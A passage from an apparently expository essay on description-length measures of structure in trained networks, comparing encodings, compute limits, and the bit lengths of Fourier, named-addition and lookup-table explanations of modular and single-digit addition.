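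Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a trained network. One adds up how far the loss during training lies above its final value. The other encodes the differences between a network's predictions and those of a teacher network at each step. The first usually gives a figure several times as large as the second, but both rank datasets similarly, especially datasets of the same kind. In separate measurements with the two codes, text had the most structure and images had the least. That ranking is better supported than any single bit count, though Finzi and colleagues don't guarantee that the two codes will always agree.

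Changing the time limit can change the result more drastically. In another experiment with rule 54, the data and the rule stayed the same while the networks got more computation. The measured structure rose at first, then dropped abruptly beyond a certain point, probably because a network could then work through the updates one at a time and no longer needed a long list of patterns.

The limit hardly matters for the two addition tables, because adding two small numbers takes very few steps. It could matter for explanations meant for people, who can't carry out long computations in their heads. Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a better model of these readers than a code that assumes unlimited computation.

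### Both examples in three languages

We can now compare the two running examples with the length of definitions left out, and with it counted in each of two base languages. One language has whole-number arithmetic and comparisons built in, and the other has only logic gates and a way to name and repeat operations. All the explanations cover only the answers.

The figures for modular addition come from earlier sections where possible. For single digits, the Fourier formula can work modulo 19, because no sum exceeds 18, and one frequency is then enough. No one has found this formula in a network trained on single digits, so it is used here only to test the language. Most of the definition lengths are rough estimates. The Fourier functions take about 500 bits to define in the arithmetic base and 5,000 in the gate base, a deliberately high figure. The operations of a transformer take about 2,000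 bits in the arithmetic base and 10,000 in the gate base. Cells marked "est." depend on these estimates.

| Description | Definitions free | Charged, arithmetic base | Charged, gate base | Margin over the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modulo 113 (table: 87,000)** | | | | |
| List of weights | 7.24 million | 7.24 million est. | 7.25 million est. | about −7.2 million |
| Fourier formula | 170 est. | 670 est. | 5,170 est. | 87,000 to 82,000 |
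| Named addition | 30 est. | 100 est. | 1,220 | 87,000 to 86,000 |
| Lookup table as a primitive | 1 | 87,001 | 87,001 | 87,000 to −1 |
| **Single digits (table: 425)** | | | | |
| Fourier formula | 105 est. | 605 est. | 5,105 est. | 320 to −4,680 |
| Named addition | 15 est. | 15 est. | 253 | 410 to 172 |
| Lookup table as a primitive | 1 | 426 | 426 | 424 to −1 |

For addition modulo 113, in all three columns, the Fourier formula and named addition are shorter than the table, and the list of weights is longer. The estimates would have to be wrong by more than 80,000 bits to change any of these verdicts. The smallest positive margin, 82,000 bits, is about 15 times the length of the longest interpreter between the small languages measured earlier.

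For single digits, the Fourier formula is 320 bits shorter than the table when the cosine is free and 180 bits longer when it has to be defined in the arithmetic base. Named addition stays shorter in every column, but its margin in the gate base is only 172 bits, less than the 206-bit interpreter for binary lambda calculus. In a stricter language with only NAND gates and no named operations, the adder takes 32 gates at 12 bits each, and the margin falls to 26 bits. The same restriction would add at most a few thousand bits to addition modulo 113.

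In both examples, charging for the language changes the built-in table from the shortest description to one bit longer than the lookup table. Charging can reverse a ranking only in this direction, because adding the length of the definitions never shortens an explanation.

Named addition is also shorter than the Fourier formula in every column, though a base language that has cosines but no remainder operation could reverse their order. Charging for the language doesn't reveal every case of memorisation either, because the explanation of the network that has stored only its training pairs is still shorter than the table after counting the length of the addition rule.
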